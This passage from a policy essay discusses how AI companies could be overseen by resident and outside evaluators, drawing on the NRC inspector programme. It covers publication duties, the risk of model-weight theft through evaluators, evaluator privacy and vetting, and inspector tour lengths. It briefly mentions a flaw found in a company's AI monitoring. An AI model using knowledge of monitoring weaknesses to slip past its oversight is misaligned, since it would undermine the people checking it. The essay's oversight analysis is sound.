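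The end of publication is more worrying than the new reporting line. Officials who answer to a president can still do honest work, but outsiders can't judge work they never see. Congress could require the centre to publish its results by a set deadline, with limited exceptions for security, and give its director a fixed term. The NRC's experience suggests that the fixed term would help less than the duty to publish.

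Private evaluators are a partial safeguard here. The White House does not employ METR, so METR can publish when a government centre stops publishing. Government inspectors with a legal right of entry would not need a company's invitation. Oversight would be harder to silence in a country with both, because the two groups face different pressures. The safeguard is weaker if a company chooses its own private auditors and the government does not check their work. Under the voluntary accord of September 2026, the companies hire the auditors, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the auditors' work.

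### Outsiders as a route for theft

An evaluator with an employee's access can steal anything an employee could. A thief or a foreign intelligence service could also bribe or threaten an evaluator, or break into their account. How much risk this adds depends on where the evaluator works.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose 300 employees can reach a model's weights, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of stealing them or letting a thief in. The yearly chance of a theft is then roughly

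300 × 0.0001 = 0.03

or 3 per cent. Six evaluators with the same access would add 0.06 percentage points. But suppose the company sent a copy of the weights to the evaluators' own organization, which had a 1 per cent chance per year of a serious break-in. That would add a full percentage point, more than 16 times as much.

Outside organizations do get hacked, and one recent victim, Hugging Face, has since discussed joining Anthropic's evaluation programme. Government offices aren't necessarily safer. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General reported that auditors found information security weaknesses at the agency's regional office in Texas in 2024, and that some controls at its training centre were not fully effective. A government office that held copies from every developer would be a more attractive target than any single company.

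Work on the company's premises is easier to control. For example, the company can require two people to be present whenever anyone handles the weights. Most evaluations do not need a copy of the weights. Evaluators will still remember what they learn about training methods, and that knowledge is harder to contain.

Security controls can also weaken an evaluator's independence. If evaluators use company laptops and the company logs everything they open, its managers can see which problem the evaluators are investigating and prepare an answer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as companies do, because their independence and results are otherwise hard to trust. Licensees often supply NRC residents with phones and laptops too, but residents have a private office from which they can call their supervisors.

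A separate security team could keep the logs and open them only if it suspected a theft, without showing them to the staff being assessed. Evaluators would also need a system for their notes that the company could not read. A government body could host it, since losing notes about a model is much less dangerous than losing the model itself.

Background checks create a similar problem, since a company that decides who is trustworthy can keep out its critics. For example, OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team. A government agency could do the vetting, as agencies do for people who handle classified information. The company could still object to someone, but only for a stated security reason that the evaluator's organization could challenge.

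### How long an inspector should stay

Residents told GAO in 1983 that they needed one to two years to know a plant well. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults that had seemed isolated, and that these patterns led them to deeper problems. If learning a plant takes 18 months, a resident knows it well for half of a three-year tour and 85 per cent of a ten-year tour.

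Most residents left long before they reached the limit on their tours, which was five years in November 1997. At that time, the average resident had been at their plant for 1.4 years and the average senior resident for 2.1. These tours were unfinished, so full tours might have averaged about twice as long, still less than five years. In the year to September 1997, 22 per cent of residents left the programme, up from 11 per cent three years earlier. Inspectors' lack of familiarity with their plants was probably a bigger problem for the NRC than their becoming too attached to them.

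Moving inspectors frequently can also reduce the number of problems they report if beginners replace familiar experts. Short and colleagues found that less experienced and less trained teams reported fewer violations, as did returning auditors.

The NRC has cheaper ways to get a fresh view. A new resident normally overlaps with the old one for about three months, according to the NRC. Residents' yearly week at another plant lets them compare it with their own. GAO described regional offices that changed a resident's supervisor every three years so that someone new would judge the resident's work.

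AI companies change so quickly that detailed knowledge of their systems goes out of date much sooner than knowledge of a reactor, which weakens the argument for ten-year tours. METR's employee found the labelling flaw in Anthropic's monitoring during a three-week visit, so a skilled newcomer with good access can be useful almost at once. Inspectors need longer to learn whom to ask and whether a manager's assurances are usually reliable, but that knowledge also stays useful for longer.

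Moving inspectors between developers also risks exposing one company's secrets to another, which is rarely a concern at nuclear plants because they seldom compete over secret methods. An evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI would still know about Anthropic's research. A gap of several months between postings would make that knowledge less valuable. With so few experts, a regulator could not leave many of them idle, but they could spend the gap on work that does not involve a competitor's secrets, such as training new inspectors.

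A tour of about two years would be a reasonable starting point for resident inspectors at an AI company. They should leave at different times, so that someone on the team always knows the company well. A few people from outside the team could spend several weeks there each year, repeating some of the resident team's tests before reading its conclusions. If they kept finding serious problems that the resident team had missed or played down, the regulator would have a reason to shorten the tours.
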